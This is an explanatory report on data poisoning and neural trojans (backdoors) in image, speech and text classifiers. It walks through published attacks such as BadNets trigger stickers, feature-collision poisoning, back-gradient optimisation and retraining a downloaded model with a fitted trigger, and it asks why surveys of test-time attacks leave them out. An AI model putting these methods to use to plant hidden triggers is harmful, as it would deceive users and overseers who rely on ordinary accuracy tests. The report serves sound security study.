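# Neural trojans and data poisoning, and why surveys of test-time attacks leave them out

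## Training, deployment and test time

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. To make a program that tells stop signs from speed-limit signs, a developer collects thousands of labelled photographs instead of writing rules. She then runs a training algorithm, which adjusts a large set of numbers inside the program until the program labels most of the photographs correctly. These numbers, called *weights*, determine the program's output for every photograph it receives afterwards. The program together with its weights is the *model*. This report concerns neural networks, which are models whose weights set the strength of the connections between layers of simple units.

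An attacker can interfere with a model at several stages. *Data poisoning* means adding or altering training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. A *neural trojan*, often called a backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the *trigger*. Both differ from an *adversarial example*, where the attacker alters the input but not the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. It dates the first use of poisoned data to plant a trojan to 2017.

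### One classifier, from data to use

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a neural network to find American road signs in pictures and classify them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs.

The sign model starts with a dataset of 8,612 images, with a box around each sign and a label for its class. At this stage, the people who can influence the model are those who take, label and store the pictures, and they may not all have the same powers. A contributor may be able to submit photographs while somebody else writes the labels. Vassilev and colleagues treat this as a separate and realistic case. Their example is malware detection, where an attacker can upload files to a shared platform but antivirus software decides which of them count as malicious. An example of data poisoning for the sign model would be a picture of a stop sign added to the dataset with the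 label "speed limit".

*Training time* is any period in which data changes the weights, before or after the model goes into use. For the sign model, it is the run that fits the weights to those images. Training can take a lot of computing, so users often pay someone else to do it. Gu and colleagues therefore consider two parties, a user who specifies the architecture (the number of layers, their sizes and so on) and a trainer who returns the weights. A dishonest trainer can add images, change labels, alter settings such as the size of each training step, or write the weights in by hand. A third party can also interfere with training by tampering with the open-source libraries that the training code uses.

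Then the trainer delivers the weights. The user tests the model on a validation set, labelled photographs that she has kept back and the trainer never sees, and accepts it only if its accuracy reaches a threshold she set in advance. Other users download a finished model from a public repository instead of commissioning one, perhaps to adapt it to the signs of another country. Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020) point out in *The TrojAI Software Framework* that an attacker who had no part in training can modify a finished model directly while a vendor stores it or while it is in transit. Corrupting the weights directly, rather than through the training data, is one form of *model poisoning*.

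*Deployment* is the point at which a model is put into use on real inputs, such as when a carmaker installs the sign model in its cars. In the simplest case, the weights stay fixed after that. The carmaker can still release a new version, and some operators keep updating the weights with data that arrives during use, which is called online training.

Once the model is installed, it is at *test time*, also called inference time, when a trained model is used on new inputs. The name comes from the laboratory, where researchers try a trained model on examples it has not seen, but the term also covers ordinary use. The inputs come from the camera, so anyone who can reach a road sign can change them. A passer-by with a sticker may be able to fool the model without access to the dataset, the training code or the weights.

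A *threat model* states what an attacker wants, knows and can change. The dishonest trainer's threat model would be roughly that he wants the model to label stop signs as speed limit signs whenever they carry a yellow square. He knows the architecture and controls all of training, but he cannot alter the architecture or look at the validation set. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, describes the contest as a game, with a set of possible actions and a cost for each side, and asks researchers to specify who moves first and whether the attacker wants any mistake or a particular one. An intruder at a door with face recognition needs a particular mistake, because the door will open only if the system identifies him as someone who is allowed in.

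### Where each attack falls

A little notation makes the differences exact. Let $D$ be the training dataset, a collection of $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is an image and $y_i$ its correct label. Let $f(x; w)$ be the output of the model with weights $w$ on an input $x$. Training chooses the weights that make the average loss over $D$ as small as possible:

$$w^{*} = \arg\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(x_i; w),\, y_i\big)$$

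The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's output departs from the correct label. Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017), in *Neural Trojans*, the paper that gave neural trojans their name, use half the squared distance between the two. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a large network, so training proceeds by small steps. Writing $E(w, D)$ for the average loss, each step computes the direction in which $E$ falls fastest and moves the weights a little way along it:

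$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha\, \nabla_w E(w, D)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. The steps continue until $w$ settles or the trainer is satisfied. At test time the model only computes $f(x; w^{*})$ to label new images, and the weights $w^{*}$ stay fixed.

Data poisoning changes $D$. The training algorithm then runs correctly on the altered data and returns different weights. A trojan ends up in $w$. With the trojaned weights $w'$, $f(x; w')$ is right on nearly all ordinary signs but gives "speed limit" for a stop sign that carries the trigger. An adversarial example changes only $x$. No one has tampered with the weights, and the attacker looks for an altered image that the model gets wrong.

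A trojan and an adversarial example can look much the same, since both may involve a sticker on a stop sign. The adversarial attack in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) used black and white stickers, which an algorithm had designed to exploit a particular classifier that had not been tampered with. It produced the intended wrong label in all of the laboratory images and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) confirms that a classifier mistook a stop sign with stickers for a speed limit sign, but also cites a 2017 finding that such attacks did not fool the best detectors, which have to locate a sign in a scene as well as classify it.

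Gu and colleagues put a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. Their trojaned model labelled the picture a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They had chosen the pattern beforehand and trained the model to respond to it, so they did not need to search for one that would work. A separate experiment, in which the trojan was meant to cause any wrong label, shows how much of the effect came from the weights. Adding yellow squares to the test signs lowered the accuracy of a model without the trojan from 90.0% to 82.0%. The trojaned model correctly labelled 86.4% of clean signs but only 1.3% of signs with the square.

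The usual definition of an adversarial example does not fully separate the two. Goodfellow prefers to apply the term to any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, even if the change is large or the attempt fails. Read literally, this includes the Post-it note. The definition separates the two only if it also requires that the model has not been tampered with.

A trojan attack requires the attacker to act on both the model and the input. Vassilev and colleagues write that trojan attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data, though they add that an attacker who controls the source code can also plant a trojan.

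### Two measures

*Clean accuracy* is the share of ordinary, trigger-free inputs that a model gets right. *Attack success rate* is the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Both measures are needed, because a model that called every sign a speed limit would have a perfect attack success rate against stop signs, but its clean accuracy would be too low for any user to accept.

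Gu and colleagues made three versions of the stop-sign trojan, each with a different trigger about the size of a Post-it note. Their results, with clean accuracy on speed-limit signs set out separately, were these:

| Model | Clean accuracy, average | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Trojan, yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
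| Trojan, picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Trojan, picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The trojans barely change average accuracy on clean images, and the model with the flower trojan scores slightly higher than the clean model. But every trojan lowered accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the class that the attacker had chosen as the false label. The drop was twelve percentage points in the case of the bomb, and a user who checked each class separately might have become suspicious. Karra and colleagues also compute clean accuracy on the classes that carried the trigger during training. Here that class is stop signs, where accuracy fell by less than two points, so the extra figure misses the larger drop.

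On an easier task, even this trace may be faint. Liu and colleagues trained ten trojaned models to recognise handwritten digits, with digits in printed computer fonts as the trigger. The models averaged 97.77% accuracy on ordinary inputs, against 97.97% for a model without a trojan, and the attack success rate was 99.2%. These are early results on small image classifiers, but they show why testing on ordinary inputs, the test most users have, gives little evidence of whether a model contains a trojan.

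### What writers mean by "poisoning"

The vocabulary is less settled than the notation. Liu and colleagues sorted attacks by purpose and used "poisoning" for attacks that degrade a model's accuracy on all legitimate inputs. A trojan leaves that accuracy almost intact, so they did not count it as poisoning, even though the attacker manipulates training data in both cases. Poisoning the sign model in this sense would mean training it on enough bad labels to make it poor at recognizing signs in general.

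Researchers never used "poisoning" only in that narrow sense. In the same year, Gu and colleagues called their way of planting trojans "training set poisoning". In 2020, Karra and colleagues used the word both ways in one introduction, describing dataset poisoning as a means of planting a trojan and data poisoning as a broader category of attack that makes a model ineffective. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (2022) treats poisoned training data as the main route for trojans and groups the other routes as "non-poisoning" attacks. *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (2022) describes ruining a model's performance as the primary goal of model poisoning, but also counts trojans as model poisoning.

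Vassilev and colleagues now use "poisoning" in its widest sense, for any attack during the training stage, and subdivide these attacks by effect and by method. Their glossary defines a trojan as a malicious modification to a model, but also allows the word to mean the pattern that activates the modification.

The definition of "poisoning" affects claims about detection. Poisoning that ruins a model is usually easy to notice because clean accuracy falls. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier attack on collaborative training in which an attacker who corrupted a tenth of the data could make the model misclassify a chosen class 99% of the time. They observe that a validation set would have revealed the attack. So "testing catches poisoning" may be true in the 2017 sense of the word but false of a trojan introduced through poisoned data. It is clearer to treat data poisoning as a method and a trojan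 as a result, since poisoned data may make a model worse without planting a trojan, and an attacker can also plant one by editing the weights.

### The question of scope

Researchers disagree about whether poisoning and trojans belong to the security of a deployed model. Isakov, Gadepally and colleagues (2019) concentrated on test-time attacks in *Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks*, which covers networks that run on phones, cameras and similar devices. They assumed that poisoning and trojans "must happen before the model is deployed". By deployment, $D$ has already been used in training and $w$ is fixed, so the attacker can manipulate only $x$.

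But the weights that the carmaker fixes at deployment may be $w'$. A trojaned sign model passes its acceptance test and works correctly in the cars for months. The harm comes at test time, when somebody puts a yellow square on a stop sign. If $w$ is fixed at deployment, are attacks on $D$ and $w$ still part of the security of the deployed model?

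## How poisoning and trojans enter a model before deployment

Researchers who disagree about scope still describe the attacks similarly. An attack before deployment may need only one bad picture in the dataset, control of the whole training run, or a copy of the finished weights. The method depends on which of these the attacker has.

### Choosing the most harmful training data

Wrong labels picked at random do some harm to a model. An attacker can do much more if he can predict how training will respond to each point he might add. Training is already a search for the weights with the lowest loss, so the attacker's search has another search inside it. He holds a set $V$ of clean examples and looks for the poison points $P$ that leave the trained model with the highest loss on $V$:

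$$P^{*} = \arg\max_{P}\ E\big(\hat{w}(P),\, V\big), \qquad \hat{w}(P) = \arg\min_{w}\ E\big(w,\, D \cup P\big)$$

In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) put the problem in this two-level form, called bilevel optimisation. The poison affects the loss on $V$ only through the weights, so in principle the attacker has to train a model for each candidate poison to find out how good it is.

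Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, found a shortcut for a simpler kind of model. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, and this gap is called the margin. Only the examples at or inside the margin, the support vectors, determine the boundary, so deleting any of the others would not move it.

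The attacker takes a picture from the class he wants to damage, say a handwritten 7, and labels it a 1. He adds the picture to the dataset and trains a support vector machine on it. Next he calculates how the loss on $V$ would change if he made each pixel slightly lighter or darker. He keeps the label fixed, alters the pixels a little in the direction that raises the loss fastest, retrains, and repeats until the loss barely rises.

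The calculation relies on the chain rule. If $x$ is the poison picture, then

$$\nabla_{x} E(\hat{w}, V) = \left(\frac{\partial \hat{w}}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{w} E(\hat{w}, V)$$

The gradient on the far right is the kind that training already uses. The difficult part is $\partial \hat{w}/\partial x$, which describes how the trained weights would change if the poison changed slightly. Biggio and colleagues could derive a formula for it because the solution of a support vector machine shifts smoothly as one point moves, as long as no example becomes a support vector or stops being one. That condition is safe to assume only for small moves, so they kept the steps short. The procedure climbs to a nearby peak of the loss, which may not be the highest.

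They tried the attack on pairs of digits (7 against 1, 9 against 8 and 4 against 0), with 100 training images each time. In the runs they show, one poison picture raised the error rate from between 2 and 5% to between 15 and 20%. The attack starts with a mislabelled picture, which the lower figures already include, so nearly all of the damage came from redrawing it. In the finished poison picture, the foot of the 7 is straighter and looks rather like a 1. When they added more poison pictures and averaged over random samples of the data, the error rate rose steadily with the share of poison, but it varied a lot between runs, which they attributed to the small datasets.

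The attacker in these experiments knows the whole training set. Biggio and colleagues call this assumption generally unrealistic but defend it as a worst case, and they add that an attacker could collect similar data and use that instead. The assumption that he can add a point to the training set is more plausible, since malware detectors often learn from files that public repositories and honeypots (machines set up to attract attacks) collect. If the operator keeps retraining the detector after deployment, the attacker can keep adding points.

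### Poisoning a neural network

The 2012 formula does not carry over well to neural networks. It holds at an exact minimum of the training loss, and training a large network usually stops short of one. It also needs the second derivative of the loss for every pair of weights, so a network with a million weights would need a table of a trillion numbers. For a model with $p$ weights, memory grows as $p^2$ and time as $p^3$.

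Muñoz-González and colleagues avoid both problems by treating training as a fixed number $T$ of small steps, as it is in practice. The poison influences every step, so the attacker can trace that influence backwards from the final weights, adding up each step's contribution. This method is called back-gradient optimisation. Storing the weights from every step would take too much memory, so the method recovers earlier weights from later ones by adding back the gradient that each step subtracted. The running time is proportional to $T$, which can be quite small. They used 200 steps for the neural network in their spam experiment.

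That network had only ten hidden units and learned from 100 emails, each represented by which of 54 words it contained. When the attacker controlled 15% of the training data, the network's error rate rose to as much as 25%, compared with 30% for two linear classifiers. But on a second task, detecting ransomware, it seemed just as vulnerable as the linear classifiers.

The same method lets the attacker choose which mistake the model will make. He relabels the examples in $V$ with the answers he wants and minimises the loss on them instead of maximising it. In a test with 1,000 handwritten digits and a linear classifier, the attacker wanted the model to classify 8s as 3s. Less than 4% poison raised the error rate on 8s from about 20% to about 50%, and most of the misclassified 8s were classified as 3s.

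An attacker who does not know the victim's algorithm can prepare poison on a substitute, with mixed success. Poison made for one linear classifier harmed the other linear classifier about as much, and harmed the neural network less but still noticeably. Poison made for the neural network had much less effect on the linear classifiers.

### One chosen input, correctly labelled

Poison that ruins a model's accuracy is easy to notice, and many attackers don't need to do that much damage. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) imagine a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. She cannot edit the competitor's messages, so she cannot use an adversarial example. She also does not want to break the filter, since that would reveal the attack. Somebody else labels the training data, but she can send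 emails to people inside the organisation and hope that the emails end up in the training set.

Their attack on image classifiers starts from two pictures. The *target* is the picture that the model should later get wrong, for instance a particular photograph of an airplane. The *base* is an ordinary picture from the false class, such as a frog. The attacker wants a poison that looks like the base to a person and like the target to the network. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the features of an image $x$, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer turns them into a class. With $t$ for the target and $b$ for the base, the poison is

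$$p = \arg\min_{x}\ \lVert \varphi(x) - \varphi(t) \rVert^{2} + \beta\, \lVert x - b \rVert^{2}$$

The first term moves the poison's features towards those of the airplane. The second keeps its pixels close to those of the frog, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. This is called *feature collision*.

A labeller correctly labels the poisoned image "frog", while the network before poisoning would classify it as an airplane. The poisoned image is therefore an adversarial example, but the attacker submits it as training data. Training corrects the misclassification by moving the boundary between the classes until the poisoned image falls on the frog side. The real airplane image has nearly the same features, so it ends up on the frog side too, even though nobody has altered it.

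This works best with a form of transfer learning in which the victim takes a public network, freezes every layer except the last and retrains that layer for a new task. Shafahi and colleagues attacked a network retrained this way to tell dogs from fish, using 900 training pictures of each. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each time with a different target and a single poisoned picture, and it always succeeded. An earlier method by Koh and Liang had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. The model's median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%. Clean accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 points from 99.5%, so a validation set would not have revealed the attack.

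The attack succeeded every time partly because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training pictures, so training could fit every picture, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues say that such a success rate is not possible in general.

A single poison fails when the victim retrains all the layers, because training can then repair the flaws in the early layers that the collision exploits. Training moves the poison's features back among the frogs and leaves the airplane's where they were. To prevent this, Shafahi and colleagues made 50 poisons from different base pictures and laid a faint copy of the target over each, at 30% opacity, so that training could not easily separate the poisons from the target. The network then classified a chosen bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. For airplanes and frogs, the attack succeeded on 53% of randomly chosen airplanes and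 on 70% of those that the network had recognised with the least confidence. The poisons made up less than 0.1% of the training data. But the network was small and classified only 74.5% of clean test pictures correctly, so these rates may not hold for a better classifier.

The attacker does not need to see the training data but does need the weights of the network the victim starts from. This is plausible when many developers start from the same few public networks. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes feature collision as reliable when the attacker has these weights, and takes up the case where the attacker lacks them. Feature collision can then fail because two networks may compute quite different features from the same picture. One approach is to make the poison collide with the target in several known networks at once, in the hope that it will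 also do so in the unknown one. This idea came from adversarial examples, which attackers had already used this way against models they could not inspect. The paper treats this approach as a baseline and instead proposes surrounding the target with several poisons in feature space, so that a last layer that puts all of them in the false class will also put the target there.

Shafahi and colleagues write that the target gains a "backdoor" into the false class. This backdoor is not a trojan in the sense used here, because it has no trigger. The attack works on only one picture, and the attacker must poison the model again to target another.

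### A trojan in a single weight

A trojan does extend to new inputs, because the attacker can add the trigger to any of them. A very small model is enough to show how it can do so and still leave every clean test unchanged. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score:

$$s = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_d x_d$$

Suppose a positive score means "speed limit", a negative score means "stop", and one corner pixel is dark ($x_k = 0$) in every clean picture. The pixel then adds nothing to the score of any clean picture, whatever its weight $w_k$. Training on clean pictures doesn't change the weight either, because the gradient for $w_k$ is proportional to $x_k$. If $w_k$ starts at 0, it stays at 0, and the pixel has no effect on the classifier's output.

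The attacker sets $w_k = 10$. A stop sign that scored $-3$ still scores $-3$, because $10 \times 0 = 0$. Every other clean picture also keeps its score, so clean accuracy doesn't change. When the attacker switches the pixel on, so that $x_k = 1$, the stop sign scores $-3 + 10 = 7$, and the classifier calls it a speed-limit sign. A stop sign that scored $-12$ would only rise to $-2$ and would still be classified as a stop sign, so the attack success rate depends on how large a weight the attacker chooses.

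He can also produce this weight without editing it directly. He copies some of the stop signs in the training data, switches the pixel on in the copies and labels them "speed limit". For each copy, training reduces the loss by raising the score, so it raises $w_k$ and the weights of the other bright pixels. The original stop signs are still in the dataset with their correct labels, and they push those other weights back down but don't affect $w_k$, because the pixel is dark in all of them. After enough steps, $w_k$ accounts for the difference between the two labels.

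### Trojans planted through data

Gu and colleagues ran nearly the same experiment on a neural network before they turned to road signs. They checked that the bottom right corner of the images in a standard set of handwritten digits is always dark, then used one bright pixel there as the trigger. In other runs the trigger was a small pattern of bright pixels. They added copies of a random share of the training images, with the trigger and a false label, and retrained the network on the enlarged dataset. They repeated this for all 90 ways of mislabeling one digit as another.

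With the single-pixel trigger, the network's error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above the honest network's 0.50%. It gave the false label to at least 99.91% of images with the trigger. Another version of the attack trained the network to answer with the next digit up whenever the trigger was present, so that a 3 became a 4. This worked on more than 99% of images with the trigger, and the error rate on clean images was 0.48%, slightly lower than the honest network's.

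A trojaned neural network has to use most of the same weights for detecting the trigger and for its ordinary task, which is why its accuracy on clean inputs shifts a little. Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker who could choose the architecture would add a second network to detect the trigger and a final layer to switch between the two networks' answers. But the user has fixed the architecture, so one network has to do both jobs. In the trojaned digit networks, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that seemed to serve only to recognise the trigger. They found no such filters in the road-sign networks, but three groups of units in a later layer became active only when the trigger was present.

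The attack on digits still worked when images with the trigger made up 10% of the training set. A larger share made the trojan more reliable but raised the error rate on clean images. Ten per cent is a lot for an outsider to add to a dataset unnoticed, but Gu and colleagues assumed a dishonest trainer, who can add any number of images. In some runs they also had to change the step size or the number of images in each step to get training to converge, which someone who only contributes data could not have done. Shafahi and colleagues cite a trojan attack by Chen and colleagues, also from 2017, that needed only about 50 training examples.

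The road-sign trojans were made the same way. The dataset records where each sign is in its picture, so Gu and colleagues could paste the yellow square, bomb or flower onto the sign at the right scale before changing the label. Attackers have since used the same method on language models, with a piece of text as the trigger and a chosen reply as the label.

A trojan can also reach users who do their own training, if they start from someone else's model. Gu and colleagues considered a user who downloads the trojaned American sign model and adapts it to Swedish signs, which fall into five classes instead of three. The user keeps the early layers and retrains the last three layers from scratch on clean Swedish pictures. The adapted model looked good on clean signs, getting 74.9% right, compared with 72.7% for a model adapted from a clean one. On signs with the trigger, its accuracy fell to 61.6%,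 while the model adapted from a clean one scored 70.2%.

The trojan that survived was weaker and still caused mistakes, but it no longer caused one particular mistake. The attacker can strengthen it by hand before publishing the model. When Gu and colleagues multiplied the weights leading into the three groups of units by 20, accuracy on Swedish signs with the trigger fell to 45.1%. The 25% drop in their abstract comes from this result. The stronger trojan also lowered accuracy on clean signs to 68.3%, which a careful user might have noticed.

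### A trojan from the vendor

In *Neural Trojans*, Liu, Xie and Srivastava consider a customer who buys a trained network, much as a chip designer buys a ready-made block of circuitry. The vendor may have trained the network to do something the customer didn't ask for. In their example, a network that recognizes faces at a door has been trained by its vendor to accept a spy as a member of staff. The spy's own face is the trigger, so he doesn't need a sticker.

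In the digit experiment, the trigger was always a printed 4. Each of the ten trojaned networks had 300 hidden units and learned from the standard 60,000 handwritten digits plus 864 printed 4s, about 1.4% of the total. The printed 4s had a different label in each network, from 0 to 9. The attack success rate of 99.2% is an average over all ten networks, including the one that learned to label a printed 4 correctly, though leaving that one out could change the average only slightly.

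Liu, Xie and Srivastava argue that, to stay hidden, a trigger should come from outside the range of inputs the customer expects. If the trigger were a kind of handwriting, some of the customer's own test pictures would contain it, and the network would get them wrong. They also point out that the customer, unlike some chip buyers, has no trusted copy to compare the network with. Networks without trojans also make occasional mistakes, so one wrong answer doesn't prove that a network has been tampered with.

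### Retraining a finished model

The trojans described so far all required access to the training process or the training data. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, presented at a security conference in 2018, Liu, Ma and colleagues started from a finished model that anyone could download, without access to its training data. Their attacker alters the model and republishes it. One of the models they used recognises faces.

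The attacker first chooses the shape and position of the trigger, for example a small logo in a corner of the picture. He then picks a unit in a middle layer that is strongly connected to the preceding layer, and adjusts the colours inside the logo until that unit responds as strongly as possible. In one case its value rose from 0 to 107. He fits the trigger to the model in this way because an arbitrary logo has a weak effect on many units at once. Using one would require changing many weights, which would damage the model's performance on ordinary inputs.

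Next, the attacker creates training images to replace the photographs he lacks. For each person the model can recognise, he starts from an average of many faces and adjusts the pixels until the model identifies the image as that person with high confidence. The images usually look nothing like the person, but they still work for training. Finally, he adds the trigger to a copy of each artificial face, labels all the copies with the one identity he has chosen, and retrains only the layers after the selected unit. The faces without the trigger keep their correct labels, so the model still recognises people as before.

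Liu, Ma and colleagues found that two shortcuts worked badly. When they skipped the artificial faces and continued training on public photographs with the trigger, the attack succeeded on 36% of pictures from the original training data. When they fitted the trigger directly to the output for the chosen identity, it succeeded on 18.7%, compared with 100% when they fitted it to a unit in the middle of the network.

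They applied the full method to five models. For the four classifiers, the results were as follows, with the accuracy before the attack worked out from the decrease they report:

| Task | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success rate, original data | Attack success rate, outside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising faces | 78.0% | 75.4% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Recognising spoken words | 99.0% | 96.0% | 100% | 100% |
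| Estimating age from a face | 55.8% | 55.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Judging the attitude of a sentence | 79.0% | 75.5% | 90.8% | 88.6% |

The fifth model steered a car in a simulator, and its trigger was a billboard by the road. It steered as accurately as before on the ordinary route, but at the billboard the car turned right and eventually left the track.

A loss of three points is larger than in most of Gu and colleagues' experiments, and a user who compared it with a published score might ask about it. The loss also depends on how visible the trigger is. A square that covered 4% of the face picture lowered clean accuracy by 22.8 points and worked on only 71.5% of the original faces, while one that covered 10% caused no measurable loss and always worked. The attacker can also hide the loss. Liu, Ma and colleagues retrained a well-known image classifier with the public benchmark data mixed in,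 and the trojaned copy scored 2.7 points higher on that benchmark than the original. They attribute such gains to overfitting. They did not upload the trojaned copy, but a user choosing between the two models by score would have preferred it.

They also claim that the attack takes less than a day even for a very complex model. Their timings do not support this for the face model, where making the artificial faces took 5,000 minutes on a laptop, about three and a half days. The other four models took about two to seven hours each. All of these times are short compared with the weeks or months they give for training such models.

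This attack changes the weights after honest training has finished and leaves the victim's training data alone, so it counts as model poisoning. Setting a weight by hand, as in the one-pixel example, is also model poisoning. In both cases the attacker changes a stored copy of the model before the victim installs it. Changing the weights in memory while a machine is running the model is a separate technique.

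### What each attacker must control

The attacks differ in how much access they require and in whether the attacker must act again at test time. In the table, "data" means examples that the victim or a dishonest trainer uses for training.

| Attack | What the attacker controls before deployment | What he must know | When he acts | What he does at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning a support vector machine (Biggio and colleagues) | One or more data points, with their labels | The algorithm, and the training data or similar data | While the victim collects data | Nothing |
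| Back-gradient poisoning (Muñoz-González and colleagues) | Up to about 15% of the data, with labels | The training data, and the algorithm or a substitute for it | While the victim collects data | Nothing |
| Feature collision (Shafahi and colleagues) | From 1 to about 50 pictures, but not their labels | The weights the victim starts from, and the target picture | Before the victim retrains the network | Nothing; the target appears unaltered |
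| Trojan through stamped data (Gu and colleagues) | Data, labels and training settings | The architecture | During training | Adds the trigger to an input |
| Trojan from a vendor (*Neural Trojans*) | The whole of training | What inputs the customer will test | During training, before the sale | Presents an input of the trigger's kind |
| Retraining a finished model (Liu, Ma and colleagues) | The finished weights, and the copy that the victim downloads | The complete model, but no training data | After training, before installation | Adds the trigger to an input |

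## The case for leaving training-time attacks out

A dishonest trainer does his part of the attack before the carmaker installs the sign model. People who survey the security of deployed models often leave him out for that reason and start with attackers who can reach the model afterwards, such as the passer-by with a sticker or a thief who wants a copy of the weights. There are better reasons for leaving him out than some of these writers give.

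### Attacks on a device

Isakov and colleagues surveyed attacks on edge devices such as phones, which run a network themselves instead of sending data to a datacentre. This can save power and keep private data on the device, and an autonomous drone cannot wait for a datacentre to respond. But conventional computer security protects a datacentre, while an attacker may be able to get physical access to an edge device.

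They sort attacks along two axes. One is the attacker's agenda. He may want to stop the device from working, learn about its user, steal the model or the data behind it, or make the network give wrong answers, which they call an integrity violation. They rank an attack as more severe if it spreads beyond one device. The other axis is the attacker's access to the device, which has five levels:

| Level of access | What the attacker can do | An attack at this level |
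|---|---|---|
| API (the device's ordinary interface) | Send inputs through the network or the sensors and read the outputs | Collect the model's outputs for many inputs and train a copy on the pairs |
| Software side channel | Also measure by-products of the computation, such as its timing | Use the processor's cache to measure the size of each matrix multiplication, and so narrow down the architecture |
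| Physical side channel | Measure power use or electromagnetic radiation from close by | Record power use while the first layer processes a user's input, and reconstruct the input |
| Probing | Read the wires between the chips | Record the model as it travels from memory to the processor |
| Invasive | Open a chip and interfere with its insides | Shine a laser on the exposed chip so that the network misclassifies its input |

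Attacks at the first two levels are easy to automate and need no physical contact. Invasive attacks usually need a specialised laboratory, and the attacker may destroy several devices before one succeeds.

A trojan is an integrity violation, so it clearly fits on the axis of agendas, but it has no obvious place on the axis that measures access to a device. The trainer who plants the trojan may never go near a device, and the device may not exist yet. This is a good reason to leave the trainer out of a classification built on access to devices, but Isakov and colleagues give a different one.

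### What "before deployment" covers

They say they focus "primarily" on test-time attacks, which they define as attacks on already trained models, because they assume that data poisoning and trojans "must happen before the model is deployed". They offer no argument for this assumption. They cite two works here, the 2012 paper on poisoning support vector machines and the paper by Liu, Ma and colleagues on retraining a finished model. Both show how to carry out an attack, but neither shows when an attack has to happen. The second is also an awkward example of an attack outside their definition of test-time attacks, since its attacker starts from an already trained model.

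An earlier passage makes the scope less clear. Isakov and colleagues write that, for completeness, they include training-time attacks that happen before deployment or during online training. In the next sentence they put attacks that take place strictly before deployment "beyond the scope of this study". The most natural way to reconcile the two sentences is that the study covers attacks during online training but excludes attacks that are over before deployment. But if every training-time attack had to happen before deployment, there would be no attacks during online training to include.

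Other parts of the survey are also hard to reconcile with the assumption. The two-axis diagram includes devices that train online as well as devices that only run a finished model. Isakov and colleagues mention predictive keyboards, which train and predict on the same phone, and cite an attack on federated learning in which a single device can plant a trojan in all the others. The assumption holds, at most, for devices whose weights never change in use.

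They probably meant it as shorthand. They call their account of attacks a short survey, and they also leave out defences against adversarial examples because, they argue, an attacker usually has to steal the model before finding such examples. Yet adversarial examples are among the main attacks they describe, so leaving a topic out does not mean they think it unimportant.

### Other reasons for the same choice

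Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) also cover only test-time attacks in *Adversarial Examples*. They assume an attacker who may know the model's architecture and weights but can change only its inputs, after training has finished. They describe this as a common assumption for online machine-learning services, whose customers can send inputs to a model but cannot change it. They call poisoning "another interesting topic" and leave it out for lack of space. They also leave out attacks on privacy and concentrate on image classification, so the omission of poisoning is little evidence of how dangerous they think it is.

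Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) give a more principled reason in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*. They write that an attacker needs a different capability to attack a system during training: influence over the training set. They therefore consider only test-time attacks and refer the reader to earlier work for a threat model that covers both stages.

Serban and colleagues add a caution that would have been useful in other surveys. A threat model describes a hypothetical attacker, and it is "a separate issue" whether that attacker is a realistic, relevant and complete picture of the dangers to a given system. Settling that issue requires knowledge of the application, the likely impact of an attack and the chances of recovery. A carmaker therefore cannot learn from their survey whether someone might tamper with its training data, and they do not claim otherwise.

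They also give a reason to study adversarial examples even if there is no attacker. A network that misclassifies a picture after a tiny change may also do badly when the data shift a little by accident, which could rule it out for safety-critical work. Because this weakness appears in honestly trained models, a researcher who mainly wants to understand why networks are so sensitive can reasonably ignore trojans, which are evidence of what somebody did to one particular model.

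Goodfellow's definition distinguishes attacks by whether the attacker alters the training data or supplies an input at test time. It also separates adversarial examples from model theft and from attempts to recover private training data. Leaving model theft out of the definition doesn't imply that it is harmless, and the same is true of poisoning.

His lecture begins with the usual assumption that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. An attacker at test time can break this assumption by sending unusual inputs or by sending the same successful input repeatedly. Someone who poisons the training data also breaks it, so the theory gives as much reason to worry about attackers at one stage as at the other.

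Researchers have also written more about test-time attacks. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2022) observe in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* that most papers on adversarial attacks concern evasion, and a review that follows the literature will mostly cover evasion too. Their own paper describes both evasion and poisoning. It defines an evasion attack as one on a "well-trained and fixed" network whose parameters the attacker has no authority to change. To poison a network, an attacker needs authority over its training data.

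### Surveys of language models and agents

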